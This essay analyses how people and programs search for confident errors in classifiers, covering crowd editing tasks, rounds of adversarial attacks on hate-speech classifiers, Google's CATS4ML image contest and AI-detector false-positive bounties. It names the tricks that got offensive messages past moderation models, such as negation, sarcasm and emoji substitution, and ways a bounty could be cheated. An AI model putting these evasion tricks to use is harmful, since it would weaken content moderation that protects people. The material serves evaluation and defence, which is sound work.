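All three reviews fit the rule, but the rule only approximates what the classifier does. The first edit produces a confident error. In the second, "dull" outweighs "best", so the classifier gets the label right.

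Vandenhof and Law ran the task on Mechanical Turk with 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, 500,000 food reviews from Amazon, and 5,000 text messages, some of them spam. They compared methods by net discoveries, the number of confident errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions. Their method beat the automatic search by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews, and 68.5% on text messages.

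These percentages depend on the price of an edit. Suppose the automatic search finds 40 errors in 100 questions, and each answer costs a tenth of what an error is worth. The net result is 40 − 10 = 30. If workers who edit find 70 errors in 100 attempts at an average cost of 0.2, the net result is 50, a gain of 67%. If an attempt costs 0.4 on average, the gain disappears. The three-page paper doesn't give the prices, the number of workers or their pay. The workers were experienced, however. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that Vandenhof required at least 1,000 approved tasks for the longer account, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*.

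To test whether the rules helped, Vandenhof and Law also had workers edit texts without a rule. The rules greatly improved the results on food reviews and text messages, but not on film reviews, where their precision was only 60.7%. About four in ten of the film reviews that fitted a rule did not get a confident positive label, so a worker who followed one of these rules would often end up with something like the "dull" review.

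The choice of which rule to show next mattered less. Picking rules at random did about as well as the system's method, which favoured rules it estimated were more likely to lead to errors and sometimes tried rules it had little data on. This is useful for an owner who wants varied errors, since random choice spreads the work over all the rules. Favouring some rules could lead people to keep probing the same weaknesses, as Ipeirotis's searchers did. Net discoveries would not reveal this problem because they count every error equally, and Bansal and Weld criticise the automatic search for the same reason.

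Part of the advantage over the automatic search comes from letting workers create errors. The automatic search can run out of errors in its collection, while people can always write more sarcastic film reviews. Vandenhof and Law report that existing and edited errors each made up a substantial part of the total, but not how many edited ones resembled the texts they had removed from the training data. The joke about the closing credits fools the classifier because it ignores word order, and would fool it just as well if no texts had been removed. The experiment therefore supports editing as a way to produce confident errors, but provides less evidence about whether editors find a particular gap in the training data.

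The method also assumes that workers know the true label, whereas in the 2011 challenge separate judges decided it. Without such a check, an edit that only the worker considers negative would count as a discovery.

### Describing a pattern instead of one case

A worker who notices that a classifier misses Spanish pornography can submit pages one by one or describe the problem once. *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) uses the second approach in a method called "patterned beat-the-machine". According to Han and colleagues, people look for patterns among confident errors, and a second classifier trained on these patterns finds more errors of the same kind.

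This changes what the owner pays for. In the earlier example, a million pages included 20,000 in Spanish, of which 20 were pornographic. Suppose the second classifier uses the description "Spanish pages with sexual terms" to find 100 pages, 18 of them pornographic. Checking all 100 at the interns' rate costs $7.50, or 42 cents an error, about half the price of an error from paid search. A searcher also has no reason to submit the other pages one by one, because the owner can already find them.

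The saving depends on how precise the description is. The description "pages in Spanish" would cover all 20 errors, but checking 20,000 pages to find them would cost $1,500, or $75 an error. A worker who has seen only two or three errors may not know which description is right. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues point out that Liu, Guerra and colleagues used patterns to detect errors without studying the quality of the descriptions.

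Sharifi Noorian and colleagues examined that question with their photographs of rooms. Their system groups similar images and picks 300 to represent the groups. Some workers list the objects that identify the scene, such as the oven, sink and counter in a kitchen. Others see the same picture with highlights on the areas that most influenced the classifier, and name what those areas show, perhaps a chair and the ceiling. The system compares the two lists and might infer that the classifier labels the kitchen a conference room because it does not use the oven as evidence. It could then mark other confidently labelled images in the same group as likely errors.

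The researchers recruited 300 workers for each task on Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them $1.15 each, about $10.25 an hour. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of marked images that were confident errors with the share of all such errors that the method marked. Their system scored 31% higher than the automatic search of Lakkaraju and colleagues. When the errors were false positives, choosing the images with the lowest confidence scores, the usual practice in active learning, did about as badly as choosing at random.

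The descriptions covered many more errors than the workers saw. On the larger collection, the 300 images contained about 20% of the errors that fit the workers' descriptions, while the system marked over 60% of them. On the smaller one, the share rose from 19% to 42%. When the researchers removed both human tasks, recall fell much less than precision, so much of the increase in coverage came from grouping similar images, and the workers mainly reduced false alarms.

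The results also varied widely between blind spots. On the larger collection, the system found all 98 confident errors caused by missing sofas in living rooms, but only 1 of the 9 linked to chairs. An average across blind spots therefore depends on which ones the researchers chose to create.

Describing a pattern is especially helpful with pictures, because workers can't edit a photograph as easily as a sentence. In 2021, before image generators were widely available, Han and colleagues considered it unrealistic to ask workers to create images that fool a classifier. Their method compares workers' written descriptions of images with the classifier's features. It selects images that have similar features but look different to people, obtains labels for them, and retrains the classifier. Han and colleagues report that this improved the classifier's labels and lowered its confidence in some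 of the remaining errors, turning them into known unknowns.

### Language models in place of searchers

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Lippmann and colleagues had 168 people and, separately, GPT-3.5 explain confident errors and write new examples. They used two classifiers, BERT and the much larger Llama 2 7B. For each error, they gave the person or GPT-3.5 an original text and an altered version that the classifier mislabeled. In one illustration, "dejected" replaces "sad" and the classifier labels the sentence positive.

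The participants and the model proposed a cause for the error they saw, such as unusual words for sadness, and a different cause that might produce other errors on the same subject. The second proposal is meant to find blind spots from which nobody has yet seen an error. Lippmann and colleagues retrained the classifier with examples written for both causes making up 2% of the training data. For comparison, they also retrained it on errors it had already made, with the labels corrected.

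In the version published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 23.43% on average and people's examples by 21.68%. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | GPT-3.5's examples | People's examples | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 28% | 44% | 6% |
| Is a film review positive? | 24% | 19% | 8% |
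| Does a sentence answer a question? | 19% | 3% | 10% |

People did best on the first task. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. Several participants didn't understand the third task, and in one test their examples increased the number of confident errors by 5%. Such misunderstandings are likely when a challenge relies on strangers, while a language model will usually follow the same instructions consistently.

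People and GPT-3.5 nearly tied on average only because of one of the twelve tests, in which people's examples removed 56% of confident errors and GPT-3.5's removed 11%. Without that test, the averages would be about 19% for people and 25% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so a current model would probably do better.

The people, paid $12 an hour, cost $1,072, which is 23 times the $46 spent on GPT-3.5. However, GPT-3.5 labeled its own examples, and in a challenge a judge would have to read them. The three training sets grew by 2,668 examples in all, and judging that many at the interns' rate would cost $200. With that added, people would cost $1,272, about five times GPT-3.5's $246, and most of GPT-3.5's total would be for judging.

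The retrained classifiers stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy, whereas Ipeirotis's team could not add errors to the training data without making their classifier worse. Lippmann and colleagues added only a small number of examples, with labels of both kinds, which may explain the difference. They measured accuracy on unaltered texts, so the number of errors on ordinary text hardly changed. They counted confident errors only after running attack programs that replace words with synonyms or change letters. The drop in confident errors therefore shows resistance to those programs and is only indirect evidence that any natural blind spot has shrunk.

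### Blind spots that nobody planted

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues provide the best evidence that these methods work beyond planted blind spots, because their system also found errors they had not planted. For example, a classifier labelled a hospital room as a bathroom because of its sink and counter. These unplanted errors added 19% to the false positives and 38% to the false negatives. The researchers could confirm them at once because the test collection was already labelled, but the owner of a working system would need someone to judge each one.

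Planted blind spots are probably easier to find than real ones. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues chose theirs from the 15 objects and relations that appeared most often in their images, and required each to occur in at least three kinds of room. Someone looking through a few hundred photographs of homes will see many sofas, but a real blind spot such as hatred of dwarves is far too rare to find by browsing that many examples.

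A test with planted blind spots can also leave out the hardest step, which is finding the blind spot. When Lippmann and colleagues used word lists to remove film reviews from the training data, retraining cut the confident errors of the affected classifiers by 74% to 81%, compared with 31% for the classifier trained on a random selection. But the researchers had written the descriptions of the blind spots themselves, knowing exactly which reviews were missing. The result shows that examples written from an accurate description can repair a blind spot, but not whether a searcher would have arrived at that description.

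Rarity would affect the two halves of "Contradict the Machine" very differently on a hate speech classifier. Workers would receive pages confidently labelled "harmless". In the earlier sample, only one of the 18,982 pages labelled harmless was hateful, so a worker would almost never find an existing error. Even an automatic search focused on pages where misses were 100 times as common would need about 190 labels, or $14 at the interns' rate, to find each miss.

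Editing avoids this difficulty because a worker can turn a harmless page into a hateful one even when hateful pages are rare. The owner then learns that the classifier would miss such a page, but not whether anyone publishes pages like it. In 2011, by contrast, every submission was a real web page.

The rules may also work less well for language models. Even for a classifier whose only input is which words are present, the rules for film reviews were right about six times in ten. A language model also uses word order and context, so short rules about single words would probably describe it less accurately. An owner could check this cheaply before hiring anyone by measuring how many of the pages that fit a rule receive a confident label.

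Planting blind spots could also help the owner of a deployed system judge how thorough a challenge is. The owner could train a copy of the classifier on data that omits, say, ten kinds of hateful page and let searchers attack the copy. If they found only three of the ten, a failure to find new blind spots in the real classifier would be weak evidence that none remained. Finding nine would make that evidence stronger, but only for blind spots as easy to find as those the owner had thought to plant.

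## Repeated attacks on offensive-language classifiers

The 2011 team never tested whether people could still beat a repaired classifier, because training on the searchers' errors made its classifier worse. Since 2019, several research groups have repaired and retested classifiers in rounds. People write messages that fool a classifier, the researchers add those messages to the training data and retrain it, and the people attack the new version.

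These searchers write short messages instead of finding web pages, so, as with edited texts, a success doesn't show that anyone posts such messages.

### Who wrote the messages and what they earned

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each. The points had no cash value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. Half the time, they also gave workers a topic to write about, such as commuting, bowling or Gouda cheese.

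Later studies used small trained teams. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) paid 20 people £16 an hour, including for training and meetings, over about four months. They used Dynabench, a website where a writer enters a message with its true label and immediately sees whether the classifier agrees. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) started from a newer classifier trained on that project's messages and had ten people attack it with messages containing emoji. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) worked in German with seven students and university employees for 30 hours each, and hired two more people for the last round.

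| | Searchers | Pay | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | crowd workers | unaffected by points | 3, plus 1 in dialogue | 6,000 |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 20 trained people | £16 an hour | 4 | 41,255 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 10 trained people | £16 an hour | 3 | 5,912 |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | 7, later 9 people | by the hour | 4 | 10,996 |

In all four studies, an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label, whatever its confidence score. The results therefore cover errors in general, and nobody reports how many were unknown unknowns.

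### How often searchers fooled each version

The table gives the share of messages that the latest version of the classifier got wrong. The emoji figures are approximate because Kirk and colleagues mainly describe the changes from round to round. For the German study, the table covers only messages that people wrote freely, and round 3 had none.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
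| Dinan and colleagues, single messages | 74% | 32% | 19% | |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 55% | 34% | 28% | 28% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 63% | 39% | 38% | |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | 41% | 35% | | 31% |

A falling rate could mean that the classifier improved or that the searchers ran out of ideas. In the 2019 study, every message in the later rounds also went to the original classifier, which let through 76% of them in round 2 and 83% in round 3, slightly more than in round 1. The searchers could still beat the old version as easily as before, so most of the fall came from retraining.

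The overall rate can also hide the error that advertisers care about most. Splitting the figures from Vidgen and colleagues by true label gives:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages passed as harmless | 49% | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| Harmless messages marked as hateful | 65% | 39% | 21% | 24% |

(The paper's text swaps the labels on these figures for rounds 1 and 4, but only the reading given here adds up to the overall rate in round 1.) False positives kept falling after round 2, but false negatives did not. The searchers' move to subtler kinds of hate could be one reason, though with the same mix of kinds as in round 2, the rate of false negatives in round 4 would still have been about 29%. The messages may also have become harder within each kind, as Vidgen and colleagues believe, since the searchers gained experience and began to borrow ideas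 from real hate sites.

### What got past the classifiers

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues had other workers write offensive messages with no classifier to beat. People then labelled 100 messages of each kind from the first round, without knowing which kind they were reading:

| | Written freely | Written to fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 13% | 0% |
| Other insulting words | 12% | 5% |
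| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

These samples are so small that chance could explain every difference except those in swearing and negation, and the difference in negation is only barely too large to be chance. Word counts over all the messages support both differences. Common English obscenities appear in 18.2% of the freely written messages, but in only 2.6% of the fooling messages from round 1 and 1.2% of those from round 3. The word "not" appears in 2.8% of the freely written messages and 9.8% of the fooling messages from round 3.

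In a further round, workers had to add an offensive reply to a conversation between two strangers. They could write messages that were harmless alone but cruel in context, such as cheerful encouragement in reply to a question about hurting oneself. The two success figures for this round are inconsistent. Workers averaged 2.89 points out of 5, but 76.8% of their messages got past the classifiers, which should have earned them about 4.7 points with two tries each. By either figure, they did better than in round 3, when they averaged 1.6. The classifiers had never been trained on conversations, so earlier retraining had not prepared them for this kind of attack.

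Indirect messages also fooled Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers most often. Over rounds 2 to 4, 18% of threats fooled them, compared with 46% of messages that implied hostility and 55% of those that praised hateful people, events or organisations.

In the emoji study, searchers began by replacing the name of a group, or letters in a slur, with an emoji. By the third round the classifier had learned these tricks, and the searchers turned to irony, satire and mockery. The share of all messages that expressed hate implicitly rose from 3.7% to 14.1%.

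Subtler messages are also harder to judge. In Vidgen and colleagues' study, agreement among the people who checked the labels fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the later successful attacks may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as hate rather than clear classifier errors.

Goldzycher and colleagues traced many of their first disagreements to specific causes, such as not having settled whether migrants from rich Western countries were a protected group, or how to label a message that quotes hate speech without approving or condemning it. They revised the definition of protected groups and told writers to hint at their attitude to anything they quoted. An organiser who pays per error would have to settle such questions before paying anyone, because a later change would make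 some past payments wrong.

### Variety without a price per error

When every error earns money, searchers have a reason to go back to a blind spot that works. Searchers paid by the hour earn the same wherever they look, so the organisers can tell them where to look. Vidgen and colleagues changed the instructions in each round:

1. In round 1, searchers used their own ideas.
2. In round 2, they worked from 22 prompts based on known weaknesses. The prompts for hateful messages included rhetorical questions, misspellings and positive words such as "love". Those for harmless messages included swearing about a bad day, insulting an object and quoting hate in order to condemn it.
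3. In round 3, they looked for real hateful material online and adapted it, with at least one substantial change.
4. In round 4, each searcher also had an assigned target, such as Muslims or women. They studied forums hostile to that group and looked for harmless discussions of it that might confuse the classifier.

In round 2, some searchers submitted the same sentence many times with only the name of the group changed, even though they were paid by the hour. In discussions, they explained that they wanted to cover more groups, but also to fool the classifier at a higher rate. A higher rate earned them nothing extra, so the score itself apparently motivated them. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates. They had a small team that met daily, which makes such a ban much easier to explain and enforce than it would be among strangers on a crowd work market.

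The prompts also led some people to write unrealistic messages, so the organisers had to remind them to write only what someone might really post.

When Vidgen and colleagues tested a classifier on messages from people whose writing it had not trained on, its scores dropped substantially, because it had partly learned the habits of the small team that wrote its training data. From then on, they drew about half of each test set from people who did not appear in the training data.

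Goldzycher and colleagues tested directly whether variety helps. They used a different way of collecting messages in each round:

- free writing
- checking machine translations of the English messages from *Learning from the Worst* that fooled the German classifier
- checking newspaper sentences that the classifier had marked as hateful
- editing difficult messages from earlier rounds so that their true label changed

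They then added 800 new messages to the original training data, taken either from a single round or from all four. They tested the classifier on the German version of HateCheck, a collection of short messages by Röttger and others in which each group checks for one known weakness. Without any of the new messages, the classifier labeled 76.8% of the collection correctly.

| 800 messages added from | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
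|---|---|
| Free writing | +2.8 |
| Translations | +1.2 |
| Newspaper sentences | −2.1 |
| Edited messages | +1.3 |
| All four | +9.8 |

Mixing may work better partly because it balances the labels. The translations were mostly hateful and the newspaper sentences almost all harmless, so either set alone could push the classifier towards one label. But the free writing was fairly balanced, at 46% hateful, and gained only 2.8 points, so variety probably accounts for much of the difference.

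The German team also used the classifier's confidence scores to choose what people read. For the editing round, the team picked messages that the classifier had labelled wrongly, or correctly but with low confidence. In the newspaper round, the classifier marked 8,056 of a million sentences as hateful, and people checked them from highest to lowest confidence. Of the 3,227 they kept, all but 48 were harmless. This is a very efficient way to find confident false positives, because published news contains so little hate speech that nearly anything the classifier flags is a mistake. The same approach would find false negatives only in a source where nearly every sentence is hateful.

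### What retraining improved

Dinan and colleagues compared the original classifier with two retrained ones. They gave one the freely written offensive messages and the other an equal number of messages that had fooled a classifier. The scores are F1 on offensive messages, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained on free writing | Retrained on fooling messages |
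|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling messages, rounds 1 to 3 | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Freely written messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The original classifier scores zero by design because the test includes only offensive messages that it had classified as inoffensive. Training on messages that fooled the classifier helped most on other messages of that kind, but training on freely written messages helped more on the other two tests.

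The loss on Wikipedia comments came from false positives. For every 100 offensive comments, the classifier retrained on fooling messages caught about 5 more than the original and wrongly flagged about 20 more harmless ones. This probably happened because searchers submitted only offensive messages, and the harmless training examples came from friendly small talk, which rarely looks offensive. The training data therefore contained few harmless messages that resemble attacks, much as searchers in the earlier example supplied Spanish pornography but no ordinary Spanish pages.

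Later studies dealt with this by collecting pairs of similar messages with different labels. From round 2 on, Vidgen and colleagues had searchers make the smallest realistic edit that would change a message's true label, such as replacing an ethnic group with the local council. Half of the messages in those rounds are such edits. The effect shows up on the English version of HateCheck. Round 1 had no pairs and was 65% hateful. After retraining on it, the classifier got 91% of the hateful test messages right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before retraining. The version trained on rounds 1 to 3 got 95% of the hateful messages and 93% of the harmless ones right.

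Overall accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. That probably overstates the progress, because the prompts in round 2 described many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues also found 21 messages in their data that differ from a HateCheck message only in capitals and punctuation. The messages from round 4 are a fairer test, since the last classifier had not trained on them. On those messages, F1 averaged over both labels rose from 61 to 76.

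In the emoji study, nearly all the improvement came from the first round. Training the classifier on about 2,000 new messages raised its F1 on emoji messages from 49 to 77, and two more rounds added nothing. Its score on text without emoji barely changed. Its accuracy on hateful test sentences in which an emoji stands for the group rose from 33% to 83%, but it still wrongly flagged 55% of harmless sentences saying that the writer's new manager belongs to some group.

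Goldzycher and colleagues report F1 gains of 18 to 20 points on their own test messages and on HateCheck, with a slight drop on posts from the web. Both studies that tested on ordinary messages therefore found a loss there. Vidgen and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues report no scores on such messages. These classifiers are several generations old and current models would start from a different level, so the scores are most useful for showing how retraining changed the classifiers.

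### A randomised check from question answering

The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues tests gains of this kind more strictly, although its task is question answering, not moderation. All 741 question writers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model could double that through bonuses. Models trained on the fooling questions typically did worse on the 12 outside collections than models trained on the other writers' questions. For BERT, the gap was more than ten points on 6 of them. Models trained only on the successful attacks also typically did worse than models trained on a random sample of everything the attackers wrote. The attackers had also moved away from questions about dates and people, apparently because the model answered those well. If moderation works the same way, a higher score on fooling messages is weak evidence of better performance on ordinary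 posts.

That comparison covered a single round. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports on 20 rounds in which workers wrote sentences that a given paragraph either supported or did not support, and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model. On about 1,000 test sentences written by experts, models trained on ordinary data did better for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the model trained on attacks made 26% fewer errors. Updating the model after every round also gave better results than having workers attack the same version throughout. The moderation studies stopped after three or four rounds, when ordinary data was still ahead in this experiment. However, the experiment used only ten paragraphs, which 20 rounds can cover far more thoroughly than everything people post online.

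### Programs as attackers

Recent moderation research mostly uses programs instead of people to search for classifier errors. *ContiGuard* (2026) describes a system that updates a toxicity detector as new kinds of disguise appear. The study produced nine kinds automatically, including symbols inserted into words, repeated letters, abbreviations and distracting text around the insult. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) looks for rewriting tricks that work on whole groups of harmful messages while keeping their intent and readability, which is closer to finding a blind spot than to collecting single errors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that automated attacks still threaten hate speech detectors despite newer models.

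Retraining on automated attacks can also reduce accuracy on ordinary messages. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) describes retraining on three ordinary messages for every attack. On the Jigsaw collection, this reduced accuracy on ordinary messages by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Switching off two of BERT's attention heads, small internal components that relate words to one another, reduced its accuracy on ordinary messages by only 0.2 points and raised its accuracy on the attacks from zero to 66%. On the ToxiGen collection, retraining worked best, raising accuracy on the attacks by 45 points for BERT and 59 for RoBERTa, and switching off heads was the weakest method.

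## Public contests and cash bounties

In the moderation studies, the researchers chose their searchers and told them where to look. A classifier's owner can instead publish rules and let anyone enter. An open call can reach people the owner would not have thought to hire, but the owner has little influence over where they search or how often they submit the same kind of error.

### Google's contest for mislabelled photographs

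In early 2021, researchers at Google invited the public to find photographs that image classifiers mislabel, in a contest called CATS4ML ("Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning"). They wanted unknown unknowns among unaltered photographs that people could label reliably.

The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million images. Programs supplied its labels, and people had checked only a small portion of them. Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues (2021), in *CATS4ML*, a set of slides for participants, announced a selection of 1.3 million images and 24 target labels. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, report the results and name only 23:

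- objects: bird, canoe, lipstick, chopsticks, muffin, pizza, croissant, American football
- roles and professions: athlete, physician, nurse, teacher, chef, firefighter, coach, construction worker, bus driver
- events: funeral, Thanksgiving, graduation
- abstract concepts: child, smile, selfie

Participants submitted pairs of one image and one label. Human raters decided whether the label fitted, and a pair scored if their votes contradicted the average score from several classifiers. In the slides' example, the classifiers mistake a bagel for a doughnut, and the photograph can score twice, as a false positive for "doughnut" and as a false negative for "bagel". Participants could keep submitting until the deadline, but had to wait for the leaderboard to update to see how they had done, much like searchers in the first version of the 2011 task. Android Police reported that Google would name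 a winner but give no prizes.

Parrish and colleagues say the contest ran for four months, but the dataset's description, reproduced in Gitstar Ranking's *cats4ml dataset*, gives three, from January to April 2021. The contest closed on 30 April, so both figures could be right if it opened in late January.

Only ten people submitted pairs to the contest, which offered no prize money. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), an earlier version of the results, reports that eight came from academia and two from industry, and that they lived in the United States, Australia, India, Japan and the Netherlands. Together they submitted more than 14,000 pairs, of which 10,668 remained after the organisers removed invalid pairs and duplicates.

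Nineteen paid raters judged each pair. A further 14 judged the 8,326 pairs on which the first raters had disagreed substantially or at least one of six Google classifiers had contradicted the majority. Parrish and colleagues treat the true label as clear if at least 66% of the ratings agree. Their counts give this breakdown:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear label, no classifier wrong | 1,784 | 17% |
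| Clear label, one to three classifiers wrong | 3,211 | 30% |
| Clear label, four or five classifiers wrong | 859 | 8% |
| Clear label, all six classifiers wrong | 710 | 7% |
| No clear label | 4,104 | 38% |

Among the pairs with a clear label, 72.8% fooled at least one classifier. The 2023 version gives 18.4%, which is the share that fooled exactly one. These figures include errors made at any level of confidence, so they don't show how many unknown unknowns the contest found. The six classifiers also aren't independent tests, because they are all variants of one design, and a weakness in that design could make all six fail.

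Raters most often explained the pairs that fooled all six classifiers by a visual resemblance, such as a bat that looks like a bird. They gave this explanation for 55% of those pairs, but for only 15% of the pairs that fooled two classifiers. For the pairs that fooled two, the most common explanation was an unusual depiction of the object.

The scoring gave participants no reason to spread their effort across labels. Birds make up 26% of the pairs. Parrish and colleagues suggest this may be because the collection has many bird pictures and they are easy to browse. Of the 2,264 pairs in which the label clearly did not fit, 81% involve chopsticks, canoes, muffins or chefs. This looks like the repeat probing that Ipeirotis saw in 2011, although each label could cover several blind spots.

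*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) describes using the submissions to build a test set for image classifiers. This avoids the 2011 team's trouble with retraining, because a test set doesn't change what the classifier learns.

### Photographs that people could not agree on

The organisers wanted photographs that people could label reliably, and 38% of the pairs failed that condition. Some labels caused far more trouble than others:

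| Label | Pairs | No clear label |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 215 | 87% |
| Thanksgiving | 94 | 83% |
| Bird | 2,781 | 52% |
| Muffin | 539 | 17% |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 8% |

A photograph can leave out what a rater needs to know. A picture of a turkey dinner doesn't show the date, and people in white coats may or may not be physicians. Even the label "bird" is ambiguous when the picture shows a painting, a team mascot or a roast chicken. For one drawing, 67% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", 60% of the Canadians rejected it, and every Indian rater was unsure. These groups are small, with at most seven raters per country for each image-label pair, but across the whole set, American and Indian raters agreed more with people from their own country than raters did overall.

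How the organisers asked the question also seems to have affected the ratings. The first group of raters said whether the label fitted, while the second saw a classifier's answer and said whether it was correct. For one photograph, 74% of the first group said there was no canoe, but 71% of the second group agreed with a classifier that had found one. Of the pairs that both groups judged, 35.8% changed category. Only 15 of the 8,326 went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse, while the rest moved into or out of the unclear category. Some of these changes must be due to chance or differences between the groups, since they contained different people and the second had no Canadians. Organisers still have reason to hide the classifier's answer from judges, who might otherwise defer to it or look for faults in it.

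Cash bounties can make disputed cases profitable. Suppose competent people split evenly over whether a page is hateful, and the classifier passes it. If one judge decides, the searcher wins the bonus half the time, so collecting borderline pages could pay better than finding real blind spots. If three judges must all call the page hateful, the searcher wins only one time in eight. The stricter rule would also reject some real errors. If each judge recognises a clearly hateful page 95% of the time, all three do so 86% of the time. The owner could pay nothing for disputed pages but keep them as evidence that the definition needs work.

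The raters in the two groups gave about 319,000 ratings in all, or 67 for each pair that had a clear label and fooled at least one classifier. A contest can pick a winner with fewer, and the published dataset originally came with five ratings per pair. But five ratings may not show whether people are nearly unanimous or evenly divided. Parrish and colleagues chose uncontroversial labels and expect more ambiguity with subjects such as pornography and violence, so organisers of a hate speech challenge should probably budget for more than one judge.

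### A bounty on human writing mistaken for AI

GPTZero is a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Its false positives are human texts that it attributes to AI, and for a student one of these could mean a false accusation of cheating. In November 2026, the company behind it, GPTZero, was offering two cash prizes for such errors:

| | $100 prize | $1,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
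| Who wins | anyone, for each accepted text | the first person to qualify |
| Minimum length | 300 words | 750 consecutive words |
| Date of the text | any | 2020 or earlier |
| GPTZero's rating | at least 75% AI | at least 75% AI |
| Proof | a link to the publication | evidence that the passage existed by 2020 and is unmodified |

The 75% threshold excludes less confident errors, but a text rated 76% AI earns as much as one rated 100%. Searchers therefore have no extra reason to look for the most confident errors, whereas the 2011 scheme gave them one.

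GPTZero puts its false-positive rate below 1 in 50,000 essay-length texts. At that rate, someone testing human texts at random would need at least 50,000 on average to find one error, so the $100 prize pays at most 0.2 cents a text. A person who pasted in one text a minute would work for 833 hours and earn 12 cents an hour, so only automated scanning makes sense. At 300 words each, 50,000 texts contain 15 million words, and the searcher loses money if scanning costs more than $6.67 per million words. GPTZero offers researchers free credits for automated access, which could cover part of the cost. The larger prize works out at 2 cents a text, but it goes only to the person who comes first.

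The search may be easier than those figures suggest. A 300-word text gives a detector less evidence than a long essay, so errors may be more common. GPTZero also compared itself with two competitors on 3,000 samples and reported a false-positive rate of 0.24%, or one in about 417. At that rate, $100 would cover an average search at 24 cents a text. The 120-fold gap between the two rates could come from a different version of the program or a different mix of texts, and the higher rate is based on at most seven errors. To be 95% sure that the rate is below the lower figure of 1 in 50,000, a tester would need about 150,000 human texts with no false positives.

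A searcher can also improve the odds by testing kinds of writing that the detector flags more often. Suppose it flags one in 200 texts of some formulaic kind. The searcher can then spend 50 cents on each text and still break even. GPTZero's rules don't exclude repeats, so each further flagged text of that kind could earn another $100 until the company fixes the weakness or stops accepting them.

A competitor, Originality.ai, has stricter rules. Its program, described in Gillham's *Originality.ai AI Detector False Positive and Bypass Bounty Program*, excludes exact duplicates and problems the company already knows about. Paying customers can claim $100 in credits for a false positive, limited to one reward per account each month. The company may also pay cash at its discretion, but only for systematic findings. These rules make repeat probing unprofitable, but they also give someone who has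 already earned a reward little reason to look for a second blind spot that month.

GPTZero's bounty page lists no payouts, and there seem to be no public reports of any. That is weak evidence that the detector is accurate, because nobody knows how many texts people have tried. If they had tried 50,000 and the error rate were exactly 1 in 50,000, they would still have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

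### Proof and "trick passages"

For the $1,000 prize, GPTZero accepts an archived web page, a publication page with the full text, a book edition it can check, or a Google document with a replay of the writing. Much of the evidence that a person wrote the text comes from its date. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a text from 2020 is very probably human. Some language models already existed by then, so the rules also exclude "early model text".

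The $100 prize has no date limit, and a link shows only that somebody published the text. Someone could cheat by having a chatbot write 300 words, posting them on a blog under a person's name and submitting the link. The detector would correctly rate the text as AI. A judge in the 2011 challenge could see that a random harmless page was harmless and reject it, but a judge reading this blog post may have no way to tell who wrote it.

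The same difficulty can lead a company to reject an honest claim. Suppose 1% of recent articles are AI-written and the detector catches all of them, while flagging one human text in 50,000. Among 50,000 recent articles, it would flag about 500 AI texts and one human text. If the company has only a link and the detector's rating, it would have good reason to reject a claim that the one human text is human-written. Searchers are therefore better off submitting old texts even where the rules don't require them.

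The company also judges claims for its own bounty, and each rejection saves it $100 and protects its advertised error rate. An outside judge would be more convincing. A searcher whose claim is rejected can publish the text and invite others to test it, but this works only until the company updates the detector.

Both prizes require "real human writing, written for people to read". GPTZero excludes repeated words or phrases, machine translation, the output of Markov chains (simple programs that choose each word based on the ones just before it) and "other trick passages". These rules serve a similar purpose to Google's ban on doctored photographs, since errors on ordinary writing better reflect the mistakes users will encounter.

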